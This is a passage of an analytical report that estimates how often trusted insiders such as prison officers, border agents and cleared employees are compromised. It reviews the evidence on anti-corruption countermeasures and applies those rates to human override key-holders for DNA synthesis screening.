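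Two other answers to Parliament give narrower counts. The service's anti-corruption unit recorded 10 cases of officers bringing in drugs in 2019 and 21 in 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. These include some officers at private prisons, so dividing by the number of officers in public prisons slightly overstates the rate. *Prison Officers* (Richards, 2026), a minister's written answer, reports that no officers were convicted of misconduct in public office over a relationship with a prisoner in 2020, and 15 were in 2025. Both counts are much smaller than the 405 dismissals, although they leave out phones, tobacco and the sale of information.

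#### Georgia and the US border

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted at least 360 contraband arrests over roughly five and a half years, or about 65 a year. The arrest rate is based on an assumed average workforce of 8,000–10,000 and would change if the true average were different.

The figures for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) are better, because GAO's *Border Security* (2012) gives both the arrests and the workforce for each year. Between fiscal years 2005 and 2012, 144 current or former employees were arrested or indicted for corruption, which CBP defines as misusing an official position for personal gain. Of these, 103 had allegedly broken the laws they were supposed to enforce, or helped others to break them, for example by letting drugs through. The other 41 cases included stealing government property and looking up acquaintances in a database. The arrests averaged 0.034%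 of the workforce a year, far below the "less than 1%" that GAO reports.

Courts had convicted 125 of the 144 by October 2012, so few of the arrests seem to have been mistakes. The same agency recorded 2,170 arrests for other misconduct, or 15 for every corruption arrest, mostly for off-duty offences such as drunk driving and domestic violence. The British dismissals may include a similar mix, which is another reason not to treat 588 per 100,000 as a rate of corruption.

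Reports about the border agency often divide many years of cases by one year's staff. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that close to 180 employees had been arrested for, charged with or convicted of corruption over 11 years, and called this less than half a percent of the agency's 44,000 law enforcement officers. That is correct, but the annual rate is about 0.04%. Judicial Watch's *Corruption at Frontline Border Agency Still a Problem* describes an internal study that found a quarter of one percent of the workforce to be corrupt, and also mentions 173 convictions. Those convictions equal about 0.29% of a workforce of 60,000, so the study may have divided several years of convictions by the workforce. If so, its figure is neither an annual rate nor an estimate of hidden corruption.

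#### Spies

Herbig's 2017 database includes 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or 2.6 a year. If 3–5 million people held clearances at any one time, that is less than one new known spy a year per million cleared people. The true rate is higher, if only because some people who began late in the period had not yet been caught. Most cleared people have nothing that a foreign service would pay much for, so the average is a poor guide to the risk among cipher clerks such as John Walker, whose access was extremely valuable.

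### Why detected rates mislead

The most obvious problem is that some insiders never get caught. The US Homeland Security Advisory Council wrote in 2015 that the true levels of corruption at the border agency "are not known". James Tomsheck, who used to run the agency's internal affairs office, explained in the watchdog group POGO's *13 CBP Employees Arrested for Corruption this Administration* that officers were probably reluctant to report one another.

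Even when an employer catches someone, the case may not enter the statistics. POGO obtained records of 207 border employees arrested between October 2004 and March 2018. The agency removed or terminated 52 of them, while 124 resigned. CBP's *Report on Internal Investigations and Employee Accountability* lists the outcomes of five corruption cases from 2021, and all five employees resigned or retired. A count of dismissals, like Britain's, would leave out all five. The British count presumably misses people who resigned before a hearing.

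Companies have even more reason to keep quiet. Several victims RAND contacted would not discuss even crimes already known to the police or the press. A bank that discovers a small theft can let the employee go without telling anyone. Prosecutors may also drop a case because the evidence is weak or, in espionage, because a trial would reveal secrets.

Enforcement drives, by contrast, raise the figures. Dismissals in England and Wales rose by 41% in a year while the workforce barely changed. The Ministry of Justice attributes a rise over a longer period, from 181 to 397, to a stronger anti-corruption unit, according to Prisoners' Advice Service's *NUMBER OF PRISON AND PROBATION STAFF DISMISSED FOR MISCONDUCT DOUBLES* (2025). But City AM's *Ministry of Justice sacks 849 staff over misconduct in three years* says the same numbers cover the whole ministry, including courts and legal aid staff,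 so these numbers do not belong in the table.

HMPPS suggests that staff have also become more confident about speaking out, but this can explain only part of the latest increase. More reporting should have led to more investigations, yet the investigation rate stayed at 3.7 per 100 staff while disciplinary cases rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per 100. Managers may have become stricter, or the cases they investigated may have been more serious.

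The number of investigators also matters, because an agency that triples its investigators could report much more corruption even if the actual amount stays the same. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that the border agency had one internal affairs officer for every 274 law enforcement officers in 2015 and one for every 193 in 2019. New York's police department had one for every 66.

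Annual counts this small also vary by chance. The border agency's corruption arrests fell from nine in 2021 to three in 2022. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, 12 arrests would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. Employees report some arrests late, and corruption investigations can last for years, so the arrests counted in a given year often reflect conduct from well before it.

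### Methods that reach undetected cases

#### Asking people

An employer can ask staff anonymously whether they have taken a bribe, but many will doubt that the survey is really anonymous. A technique called randomised response gives them better protection. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the overall rate is still recoverable:

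share who took a bribe = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1

If 520 of 1,000 officers answer "yes", the estimate is 4%. The coin tosses add so much noise that the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true figure could be zero. Narrowing the margin to one point would take nearly 40,000 officers. The method could therefore detect widespread bribery in a prison service but not a rate of 34 in 100,000. Some corrupt officers will also answer "no" whatever the coin shows.

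The border agency gives job applicants a polygraph (lie-detector) test, with interviews before and after. GAO counted 11,149 tests given between January 2008 and August 2012, and applicants failed 46% of them. One applicant admitted that his brother-in-law, a drug smuggler, had asked him to use the job to help bring in cocaine.

Nearly half of the applicants failed, but surely not all of them were planning to smuggle. The failures include people who did not turn up, and nervousness can look like deception on a polygraph. The annual failure rate also rose from 31% to about 50% as the agency expanded testing, which could reflect stricter examiners or different applicants. The tests covered only applicants, not serving officers.

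#### Testing people

An integrity test creates an opportunity for misconduct and records who takes it. For example, an undercover agent might offer an officer a bribe. Testing officers at random has a major advantage over counting arrests, because the results do not depend on who is already under suspicion.

Most publicly known stings are aimed at suspects. To calculate a rate from the sting at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, we would need to know how many airline employees the agents approached and how they chose them. An agent who persists or offers an unrealistic sum may also corrupt someone no criminal would have reached.

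A sting measures the share of people who accept a bribe when offered one, which is different from the base rate of bribe-taking. If 2% of officers receive an offer in a year and 5% of those accept, 0.1% of all officers take a bribe that year. A sting that approached every officer would find that 5% accept.

The border agency must randomly drug test at least 10% of staff in sensitive jobs each year. It carried out 15,565 random tests in the 2009–2011 fiscal years, and more than 99% were negative. Random tests have fewer problems than arrest counts because the agency does not need to suspect anyone first. However, employees received two hours' notice, which gave drug users time to dilute their samples. The tests also detect only recent drug use, so they do not measure how many employees take bribes.

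Measuring rare behaviour takes very many tests. If 3,000 randomly chosen officers all refused a realistic bribe, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would accept. Ruling out a rate as low as the border agency's 34 in 100,000 would take almost 9,000 refusals, and officers would have started warning each other about the tests long before then.

#### Looking for traces

Corruption sometimes leaves a pattern in ordinary records, as it did in the customs assignments at Madagascar's main port. Researchers can look for such patterns without needing corrupt staff to confess or agree to take part.

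The result may not be a base rate, though. In Madagascar, 10% of declarations came from suspicious pairs, but that does not mean 10% of inspectors were compromised. The method also needs a benchmark for honest behaviour. Random assignment provided one in Madagascar, but nobody knows how often an honest engineer would open a sensitive file.

#### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish, estimates how many cases are missing from both of two incomplete lists. Suppose searches at prison gates identify 40 corrupt officers in a year. A separate team examines phones seized from prisoners and identifies 30 corrupt officers, 10 of whom are also on the first list.

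The phone team found 10 of the 40 officers caught at the gates, or 25%. If it found the same share of all corrupt officers, its 30 represent a quarter of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

The two lists contain 60 different people, so about 60 others remain undetected. The estimate is imprecise because only 10 people appear on both lists, and the true total could plausibly be from about 70 to 160.

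The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other. If the gate staff tell the phone team whom to look for, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Officers careful enough to avoid both searches and phones also make the estimate too low, because they appear on neither list. If the gate searches mostly catch drug smugglers and the phones mostly reveal relationships, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. A prison service that kept the two lists separate could run this calculation cheaply and learn more than it does from counting dismissals.

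### Estimated ranges

A detected rate can be converted into a rough base rate by making two assumptions, one about the share of schemes that investigators eventually uncover and one about how long a scheme lasts:

share compromised during a year = (detected rate ÷ share uncovered) × (length in years + 1)

The extra year is there because a scheme rarely begins on 1 January. A two-year scheme that starts on a random date will fall in three calendar years on average.

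For example, if the border agency detects 34 cases per 100,000 staff a year and these are a fifth of the total, 170 schemes per 100,000 staff begin each year. If each lasts two years, about 510 people per 100,000, or 0.5%, are compromised at some point in a given year. The next table assumes investigators uncover between a fifth and a half of all schemes.

| Role | Detected per 100,000 a year | Assumed length | Estimated share compromised in a year |
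|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia prison staff (contraband) | 650–820 | 1 year | 3–8% |
| Prison officers in England and Wales (drugs or relationships) | 88–151 | 1 year | 0.4–1.5% |
| US border agency staff (corruption) | 9–34 | 2 years | 0.05–0.5% |
| People with US clearances (spying) | 0.05–0.09 | 5 years | 0.0006–0.003% |

The estimates depend most on the assumed detection rate, which is a guess. If investigators uncover only one scheme in 20, the upper figures should be four times higher. One loose check on the prison estimates comes from Baltimore's jail, which is notorious for corruption. Investigators there had wiretaps and cooperating witnesses but still charged less than 4% of the staff, so Georgia's true rate may be nearer 3% than 8%.

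The table omits bank employees, dockers, airport workers and lottery staff because there is no count of corrupt employees in a workforce of known size. The loss of billions at one bank shows how much damage a corrupt employee can do, but not how many corrupt employees there are.

### Which differences are real

Prison staff are very probably compromised more often than border staff. Georgia's prisons detect at least 19 times as many cases per employee as the border agency. Part of that gap comes from definitions, since Georgia arrests people for bringing in tobacco, which has no close equivalent at the border. But differences in detection could explain the rest only if the border agency missed a far larger share of its cases. Prisoners also have months to try to corrupt the same officer, while a smuggler may see a border officer for a minute.

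Georgia's 650–820 and the 588 in England and Wales look similar only because Georgia's figure covers contraband and the British one covers every kind of misconduct. On the narrower British counts, Georgia's rate is four to nine times higher. Part of that difference may be real, given Georgia's low pay and staff shortages, but Georgia's figure counts arrests, while the narrower British ones count convictions and recorded cases.

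Spying by cleared employees is so much rarer than smuggling by prison officers that no plausible error in the estimates could explain the difference. But nearly every prison officer meets people who would pay for a favour, while most cleared employees never meet a foreign intelligence officer, so the difference does not show that vetting makes cleared people thousands of times more honest.

Within the border agency, the risk of corruption seems to depend on the kind of work. POGO's records include 127 arrests of officers who staff the crossings and 80 of Border Patrol agents, who mostly patrol between them. The two groups were similar in size, and so large a difference would rarely arise by chance. An officer in a booth can let a particular car through, which is easier to sell than a gap in a patrol. Location matters less than the south-western border's reputation suggests. That border accounted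 for 65% of the agency's corruption arrests between 2005 and 2012, but it also had 52–57% of the officers and agents.

The agency's arrest rate has fallen too. At the 2005–2012 rate, there would have been about 43 corruption arrests in 2021 and 2022 combined, but there were only 12. The drop is too large to be chance, but we can't tell whether officers became more honest or harder to catch. The agency had finished a hiring surge and begun giving all applicants polygraph tests, and either change might have reduced corruption.

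Comparisons between agencies are less reliable. HSToday reports that an advisory panel found the border agency's corruption arrests per head "far exceed" those at other federal law enforcement agencies. The Cato Institute found that from 2005 to 2019 the Border Patrol dismissed people for discipline or performance 40% more often than federal prisons dismissed their officers. But these figures include dismissals for poor performance, which is not corruption, and an agency may dismiss more people because it is stricter.

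The share of insiders who are compromised can also vary widely between places, even in the same job. If the two inspectors behind most of the tax losses at Madagascar's main port were both corrupt, at least two of its roughly 16 inspectors, or 12%, were compromised. That is more than 20 times the upper estimate for the American border agency. A rate measured for the same job elsewhere may therefore be a poor guide to an organisation's own.

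## Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

An organisation that can't measure how many of its insiders are compromised will struggle to tell whether a countermeasure has reduced the number. Randomised trials give the best evidence because chance decides who gets the measure, so other differences between the groups should average out. Natural experiments, in which a government changes something for one group and leaves a similar group alone, are nearly as good. Correlations are weaker evidence, since companies that choose to hold surprise audits probably differ in other ways from companies that don't. Case reviews can show how a measure fails, but seldom how often it works.

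Most advice on nuclear insiders comes from case reviews. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, explain that few nuclear cases are public, so researchers have drawn lessons from casinos, drug companies and jewel thefts. One such study based its nine recommendations, including constant video surveillance, partly on interviews with security managers. Interviews cannot establish that the cameras reduce theft.

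### Audits of Indonesian village roads

One of the best trials of a measure against corruption took place in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, in 2003 and 2004. The villages were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel, typically using government grants of about $8,800. Local officials could steal by billing for more rock than they had bought, or for work villagers had done unpaid. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, randomly selected some villages to be told, before building began, that auditors would definitely come.

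Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. This gave a measure of theft that did not depend on anyone's confession:

missing spending = what the village reported − what the road should have cost

Some material is always lost in construction, so Olken also built test roads to find out how much to allow for.

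In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The estimated fall ranges from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the statistical method and the items included, and Olken puts it at about eight. Audits therefore prevented perhaps 30% of the theft. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself, because the results were similar whether the auditors came during construction or only after it.

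Even so, nearly a fifth of the money disappeared in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of these villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, which are suspicious without proving theft. Prosecutions were rare. The auditors read out their findings at a public meeting, however, and where the village head faced an election within two years, the missing share fell to about 6%. That estimate comes from a smaller group of villages, but it suggests that audits work better when somebody can punish the wrongdoing they reveal.

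Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Corruption may have moved to somewhere less visible, though officials may also have had innocent reasons, such as trusting relatives to work harder.

Olken also tested supervision by villagers. Invitations raised attendance at meetings about the project by about 40% but had no clear effect on total missing spending. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village officials could give them mainly to their supporters. Managers could similarly interfere with complaints about themselves if their company routes those complaints through them.

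These results probably apply best to thefts that leave a discrepancy, such as the unrecorded guarantees at Punjab National Bank. Audits are much less useful against copying, as John Walker's case showed.

### Pay, bonuses and rotation

Higher pay should discourage bribery by giving an employee more to lose. Suppose an officer earns $20,000 a year more than she could elsewhere and expects to work for ten more years. Dismissal would cost her $200,000, but if the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected cost of taking a bribe is $10,000. Doubling either her pay advantage or the chance of catching her would raise this to $20,000, but improving detection may be much cheaper.

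Ghana doubled its police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribe-taking on its roads, while neighbouring countries left theirs unchanged. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2015) used this as a natural experiment, comparing bribes on more than 2,100 truck trips in the region. Ghana's police put more effort into collecting bribes after the raise, and drivers paid them more in total. This is strong evidence that raises can fail when the risk of punishment stays low, though one country's experience does not prove that they never help.

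Performance bonuses can also raise bribes. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) describes a randomised trial in Punjab, Pakistan, in which some property-tax collectors received bonuses linked to their performance. After two years, their areas brought in about 10% more revenue. But most of the gain came from a small number of properties, and most owners paid no extra tax and reported higher bribes. A collector who loses part of a bonus by under-assessing a property can demand a larger bribe to make up for it.

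Staff rotation makes it harder for a briber and an official to build a relationship. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports a laboratory game in which one player could bribe another. Bribes were lower when players changed partners every round than when they kept the same partner. The game probably overstates how well rotation works, because real officials can warn a successor's customers or recommend a corrupt colleague. The closest evidence to a field test comes from Madagascar, where having an outside company assign customs declarations almost eliminated suspicious pairings until IT staff found a way around it.

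### Controls and losses in the fraud examiners' survey

The largest body of data on workplace fraud comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate it. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The table compares organisations that had a given control when the fraud happened with those that did not.

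| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Active monitoring of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
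| Hotline for reports | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Organisations in the survey that used surprise audits had half the losses of those that didn't, but this doesn't show that the audits caused the difference. The same was true of organisations with a code of conduct, and it's hard to believe that a document does as much as an unannounced inspection. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses. Well-run organisations probably have many controls at once, so the lower losses associated with any one control are partly due to the others.

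The survey also covers only discovered frauds. Suppose five similar companies each suffer one fraud, with losses of $10,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. If only the three largest are discovered without audits, the median known loss is $200,000. If audits uncover all five, the median falls to $100,000, so audits appear to halve losses even though the same amount was stolen.

Each investigator described the largest case they had handled since January 2024, and ACFE could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. Organisations whose controls prevented fraud altogether do not appear in the data. The shorter durations are slightly more persuasive than the lower losses, because it is easy to see how a surprise audit could end a fraud early, but the same biases affect both.

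After allowing for how common fraud training was, employees in the ACFE survey who had it were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained employees to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE reports that they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, so making them easier to submit still seems sensible.

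### Vetting and lie detectors

In the same survey, 64% of employers had checked the offender's background before hiring. 88% of those checks found nothing worrying, and in the other 12% the employer found a warning sign and hired the person anyway. The survey can't show how much fraud the checks prevented, because it leaves out the people they kept from being hired. But most offenders had no record to find, as ACFE reports that 88% had never faced a fraud charge.

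Loyalties can also change after hiring. Bunn and Sagan recount that the chief guard of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official, killed him in 2011 after working with the family for seven years. Periodic checks may catch such changes. This is one purpose of the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people who handle nuclear weapons and can remove them if they become unreliable, for instance through drug abuse or mental illness.

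Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, examined the programme at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, which had about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 5,000 servicemen at the base, 1,024 were certified. Within a year, certified servicemen were responsible for two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide, according to the Nautilus Institute's summary. If each case involved a different man, that is about one in 250 of those certified.

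None of the four tried to steal or misuse a weapon, and Abrams may have chosen Bangor because it had such a bad year. We would also need the rate among the roughly 4,000 servicemen without certification to find out whether the programme reduces violence. The cases do show that a certified person can be dangerously unstable without the programme detecting it in time.

Removal rates do not show whether a programme works. A programme that removes 4% of its members a year may be catching dangerous people, or it may be removing heavy drinkers who would never have harmed anyone. A fall to 2% could mean better recruits or more lenient supervisors. The Nautilus Institute's paper warns that a shortage of qualified staff may push the military towards lower standards, which would also reduce removals.

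Lie detectors also have a problem that affects any test for something rare. Suppose a test fails 80% of corrupt applicants and wrongly fails 10% of honest ones, which are generous assumptions for a polygraph. The table shows the results for 10,000 applicants.

| Corrupt applicants | Corrupt applicants who fail | Honest applicants who fail | Share of failures who are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 900 | 47% |
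| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

In the middle row, more than nine in ten of the people who fail are honest, but the test still reduces the corrupt share from 1% of everyone tested to about 0.2% of those who pass. An employer with plenty of applicants might accept that trade-off. It would be much harder to justify for existing staff, since each round of tests would put about a tenth of the honest employees under suspicion.

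The same arithmetic applies to the US border agency, whose applicants failed 46% of their polygraphs. Even if 5% of applicants had planned to take bribes and the test had caught all of them, about 89% of the failures would have come from applicants with no such plan. Some of these applicants had probably lied about something else that mattered, such as drug use, so not all of their failures were mistakes. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of corruption among officers who passed the test and officers hired without it, but none has been published.

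Determined spies can also pass or avoid polygraph tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed more than one. Bunn and Sagan describe how Robert Hanssen knew which FBI jobs would require a polygraph and avoided them.

### Warning signs look clearer afterwards

In a study of computer sabotage, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite this figure as evidence that organisations ignore obvious signs. The Nautilus Institute's paper traces it to a 2005 study of 49 cases by Keeney and colleagues. The figure presumably covers only the cases with enough information, since no whole number out of 49 gives 97%.

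The study started with known saboteurs and looked back at their behavior. To know whether the signs predict sabotage, we also need to know how many harmless employees show them. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a future saboteur, 97% of saboteurs cause concern beforehand, and so do 10% of everyone else. In a company of 10,000, about ten saboteurs and 999 harmless people would cause concern, so only about 1% of the people causing concern would be saboteurs.

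Hindsight probably inflates the 97% as well. When investigators ask about the culprit after an attack, colleagues remember a quarrel or an odd remark they would otherwise have forgotten. Investigators don't ask the same questions about other employees. A later analysis found that 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute, but a large employer has many such events every month.

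ACFE's list of 20 warning signs for fraud has the same weakness. At least one of them applied to 84% of offenders, but the list includes financial difficulties, divorce and complaints about pay, which are also common among honest employees. Refusing to take holidays is a more promising sign, because an offender may fear that whoever covers the job might discover the fraud. Compulsory holidays subject everyone's work to this check without requiring any judgement about character.

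Some warning signs are serious enough to report even if the person is unlikely to be a threat. Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants, where he had unescorted access to non-vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some of them about a coming holy war. None of them seems to have reported this, though the rules required them to. In 2010 he was arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

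The Nautilus Institute summarises a survey in which staff at a large energy organisation were asked what would stop them from acting on such behaviour. The main barriers were doubt about whether they had understood it correctly and not knowing what to do. The survey measured what people thought they would do, but both problems are cheap to address. Monitoring also sometimes succeeds. According to the institute's paper, a US government insider-threat programme probably prevented a mass attack planned by Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant.

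Most people who show warning signs are harmless, so the first response should do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. A manager can have a private conversation, get a second opinion or briefly restrict the most sensitive access. If every report threatens a colleague's career, people will withhold reports, as Jack Teixeira's supervisors did.

### Extra guards and second signatures

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. He gave three reasons:

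- Common causes: a new guard may be corrupt, or the same failure may disable several guards together. Indira Gandhi's two assassins were both her guards.
- Shirking: people do less when they assume that somebody else will do the job.
- Overcompensation: managers who feel safer take more risks, so overconfidence uses up the extra protection.

A numerical example illustrates the first reason. Suppose outsiders have a 0.2% chance a year of robbing a site with 10 guards and a 0.1% chance if it has 20. Each guard also has a 0.01% chance a year of helping a thief. Doubling the guards cuts the outside risk by 0.1 percentage points but raises the inside risk by the same amount, so the total stays at 0.3%. If each guard is ten times less likely to help a thief, doubling the guards cuts the total from 0.21% to 0.12%.

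*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation of a simple security system and finds support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but its results depend on its assumptions.

The Indonesian villages provide better evidence for shirking. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that encouraging villagers to supervise the road projects greatly reduced missing money where no audit was due, but the effect disappeared in villages that expected an audit. The study involved villagers rather than guards, and the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment ended, but it is what we would expect if people leave the work to the auditor.

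Overcompensation is harder to document, and the closest example in Bunn and Sagan concerns accidents rather than theft. In 2010 a Japanese prefecture with a large nuclear plant planned a drill simulating a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The regulator advised that this would alarm residents unnecessarily, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The Fukushima disaster occurred in March 2011, at a plant elsewhere in Japan.

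Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds other possible side effects, such as guards ceasing to feel like valued members of a team, and mentions interviews suggesting that these occurred at some American plants after 2001. But he says such arguments prove only that managers should think carefully about numbers, not that more guards bring no substantial benefit. This seems right, and whether more guards help will vary from site to site.

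Sagan's first objection applies less to the two-person rule. Each new guard gives a thief another chance when any one guard can let the thief in, but under the two-person rule both key-holders must approve, so the thief needs both. The rule adds almost no protection if the second person signs without looking, and Dumas (2001) warns more generally that giving a task to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice.

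The rule's main benefit may be that it forces a corrupt employee to approach a colleague. Suppose 5% of colleagues would join in, 20% would report the approach, and the rest would refuse and keep quiet. An employee who keeps asking has a 20% chance (5 ÷ 25) of finding an accomplice before being reported. If only 1% would report, the chance rises to 83% (5 ÷ 6). The rule therefore works badly where staff fear reprisals for speaking up.

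Nobody seems to have tested the two-person rule in a randomised trial, and the case evidence is mixed. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium alone at a laboratory without the rule, and 51% of the frauds in ACFE's survey had a single perpetrator, so the rule might prevent or complicate many thefts. But the other 49% involved at least two people, and about half of the accomplices were fellow employees. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more, though this may be partly because larger frauds need more people.

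Threats are another weakness, as the Northern Bank robbery showed. A study of 23 high-value heists, which Camp and Williams summarise, found that coerced insiders were the most common kind of inside help. Coercion was much rarer among the American spies and the insiders in the RAND study. But the heists were chosen for their high value, so they may better represent what someone holding the keys to something very dangerous would face. Keeping key-holders' identities secret and giving them a way to signal distress would help more against threats than another loyalty check.

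### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect | Quality of evidence | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, announced audits | About 30% less missing money | Randomised trial, in villages | Officials shift to what auditors don't check |
| Bonuses for results | More tax revenue, but higher bribes | Randomised trial, of tax collectors | Officials gain bargaining power |
| Higher pay | More bribe-taking in Ghana | Natural experiment in one country | The risk of punishment stays low |
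| Assignment of cases by an outsider | Suspicious pairings almost vanished | Natural experiment at one port | Insiders bypass the system |
| Rotation and compulsory holidays | Smaller bribes in a game; losses about half as large | Laboratory experiment and correlation | Managers ignore the policy |
| Surprise audits and data monitoring | Losses about half as large | Correlation | Insiders get advance warning |
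| Background checks and reliability programmes | Unknown | Case reviews and surveys of offenders | People change after hiring |
| Polygraphs | Unknown | Failure rates and case reviews | Most people who fail may be honest |
| Reports of warning signs | Tips expose 43% of known frauds, but prediction is poor | Surveys and case reviews of offenders | Colleagues stay silent, or too many people look suspicious |
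| Searches of all airport workers | Unknown | Expert judgement and case reviews | Workers can misuse equipment already inside |
| Two-person rule | Probably prevents many lone thefts | Case reviews and probability arguments | Collusion, shared threats or careless approval |
| Extra guards | May help or harm | Simulation and case reviews | Corrupt guards, shirking and overconfidence |

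## What insider rates imply for proof-gated systems with human overrides

Suppose 200 people can each sign an override that lets the DNA synthesisers in a country's laboratories fill an order the specification would block. Even if nearly all of them are honest, one corrupt signer is enough to get such an order through. We can calculate the chance that at least one of them is compromised, and how much requiring a second signature would reduce the risk of a corrupt override.

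### The chance that somebody is compromised

Let p be the share of key-holders who are compromised in a year, and N the number of key-holders.

1. The chance that a given key-holder stays honest all year is 1 − p.
2. If key-holders go wrong independently of one another, the chance that all N stay honest is (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.5% and N is 200, the result is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 0.5% matches the upper estimate for US border staff, but it is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a rate for people who hold override keys.

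If each of 200 trusted people has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the system is more likely than not to include at least one compromised person that year. Cutting the group to 20 would reduce the chance to about 10%. Making each of the 200 people ten times less likely to be compromised would have the same effect, but no known countermeasure comes close to that. Audits that were certain to happen, among the best-supported countermeasures, reduced theft in Indonesian villages by about 30%.

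The 63% is not the chance of a disaster, because a compromised key-holder might only take money to speed up harmless orders, or might get caught before causing one.

### Adding a second signature

Now suppose that an override needs two signatures, from any two of the 200. The attacker needs at least two compromised key-holders, so we also have to subtract the chance that there is exactly one:

chance of exactly one = N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ = 200 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 37%

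chance of at least two ≈ 100% − 37% − 37% = 26%

The second signature helps less than one might expect because any two of the 200 people can approve an override, and they form 19,900 pairs. Two compromised people would still have to find each other, but that is easy if the same person recruited both.

Giving every key-holder one permanent partner leaves only 100 pairs that can approve anything. If partners are compromised independently, the chance that both members of a given pair are compromised is p², or 0.0025%. The chance that both members are compromised in at least one of the 100 pairs is 1 − (1 − p²)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. This is roughly a hundredth of the 26%, with the same people and the same number of signatures.

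But permanent partners get to know each other well. Suppose a compromised key-holder recruits their partner one time in ten. The probability that both members of a given pair are compromised is then 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of 100 pairs rises to about 5%. This assumes that the 0.5% already includes people recruited by their partners. If it doesn't, the chance is about 10%, because either partner could recruit the other.

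The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it may not be pessimistic. Nearly a third of the crimes in RAND's study involved at least two insiders, although most of those insiders could choose their accomplices. Once partners can recruit each other, preventing recruitment within pairs helps as much as preventing the first bribe, because halving the chance of either halves the risk.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p, taken from the estimates for existing jobs.

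| Assumed p | Job with a similar estimate | At least one of 200 | Any two of 200 | Both members of at least one of 100 independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | Americans with clearances, spying (upper estimate) | 0.6% | 0.002% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 0.05% | US border staff (lower estimate) | 10% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| 0.5% | US border staff (upper estimate) | 63% | 26% | 0.25% |
| 3% | Georgia prison staff (lower estimate) | 99.8% | 98% | 9% |

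People who can override a valuable safeguard should expect far more approaches from recruiters than the average person with a clearance, so the rate in the top row probably understates their risk, even if they are vetted like intelligence staff.

A system could also pick two key-holders at random for each request. If exactly two of the 200 were compromised, the chance of picking both would be one in 19,900. An attacker who submitted 1,000 requests would still have about a 5% chance of success, so the system would need to limit requests, and honest key-holders would need to report suspicious ones. The person who runs the selection software could also steer requests to compromised key-holders, much as IT staff in Madagascar steered customs declarations.

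### What the model leaves out

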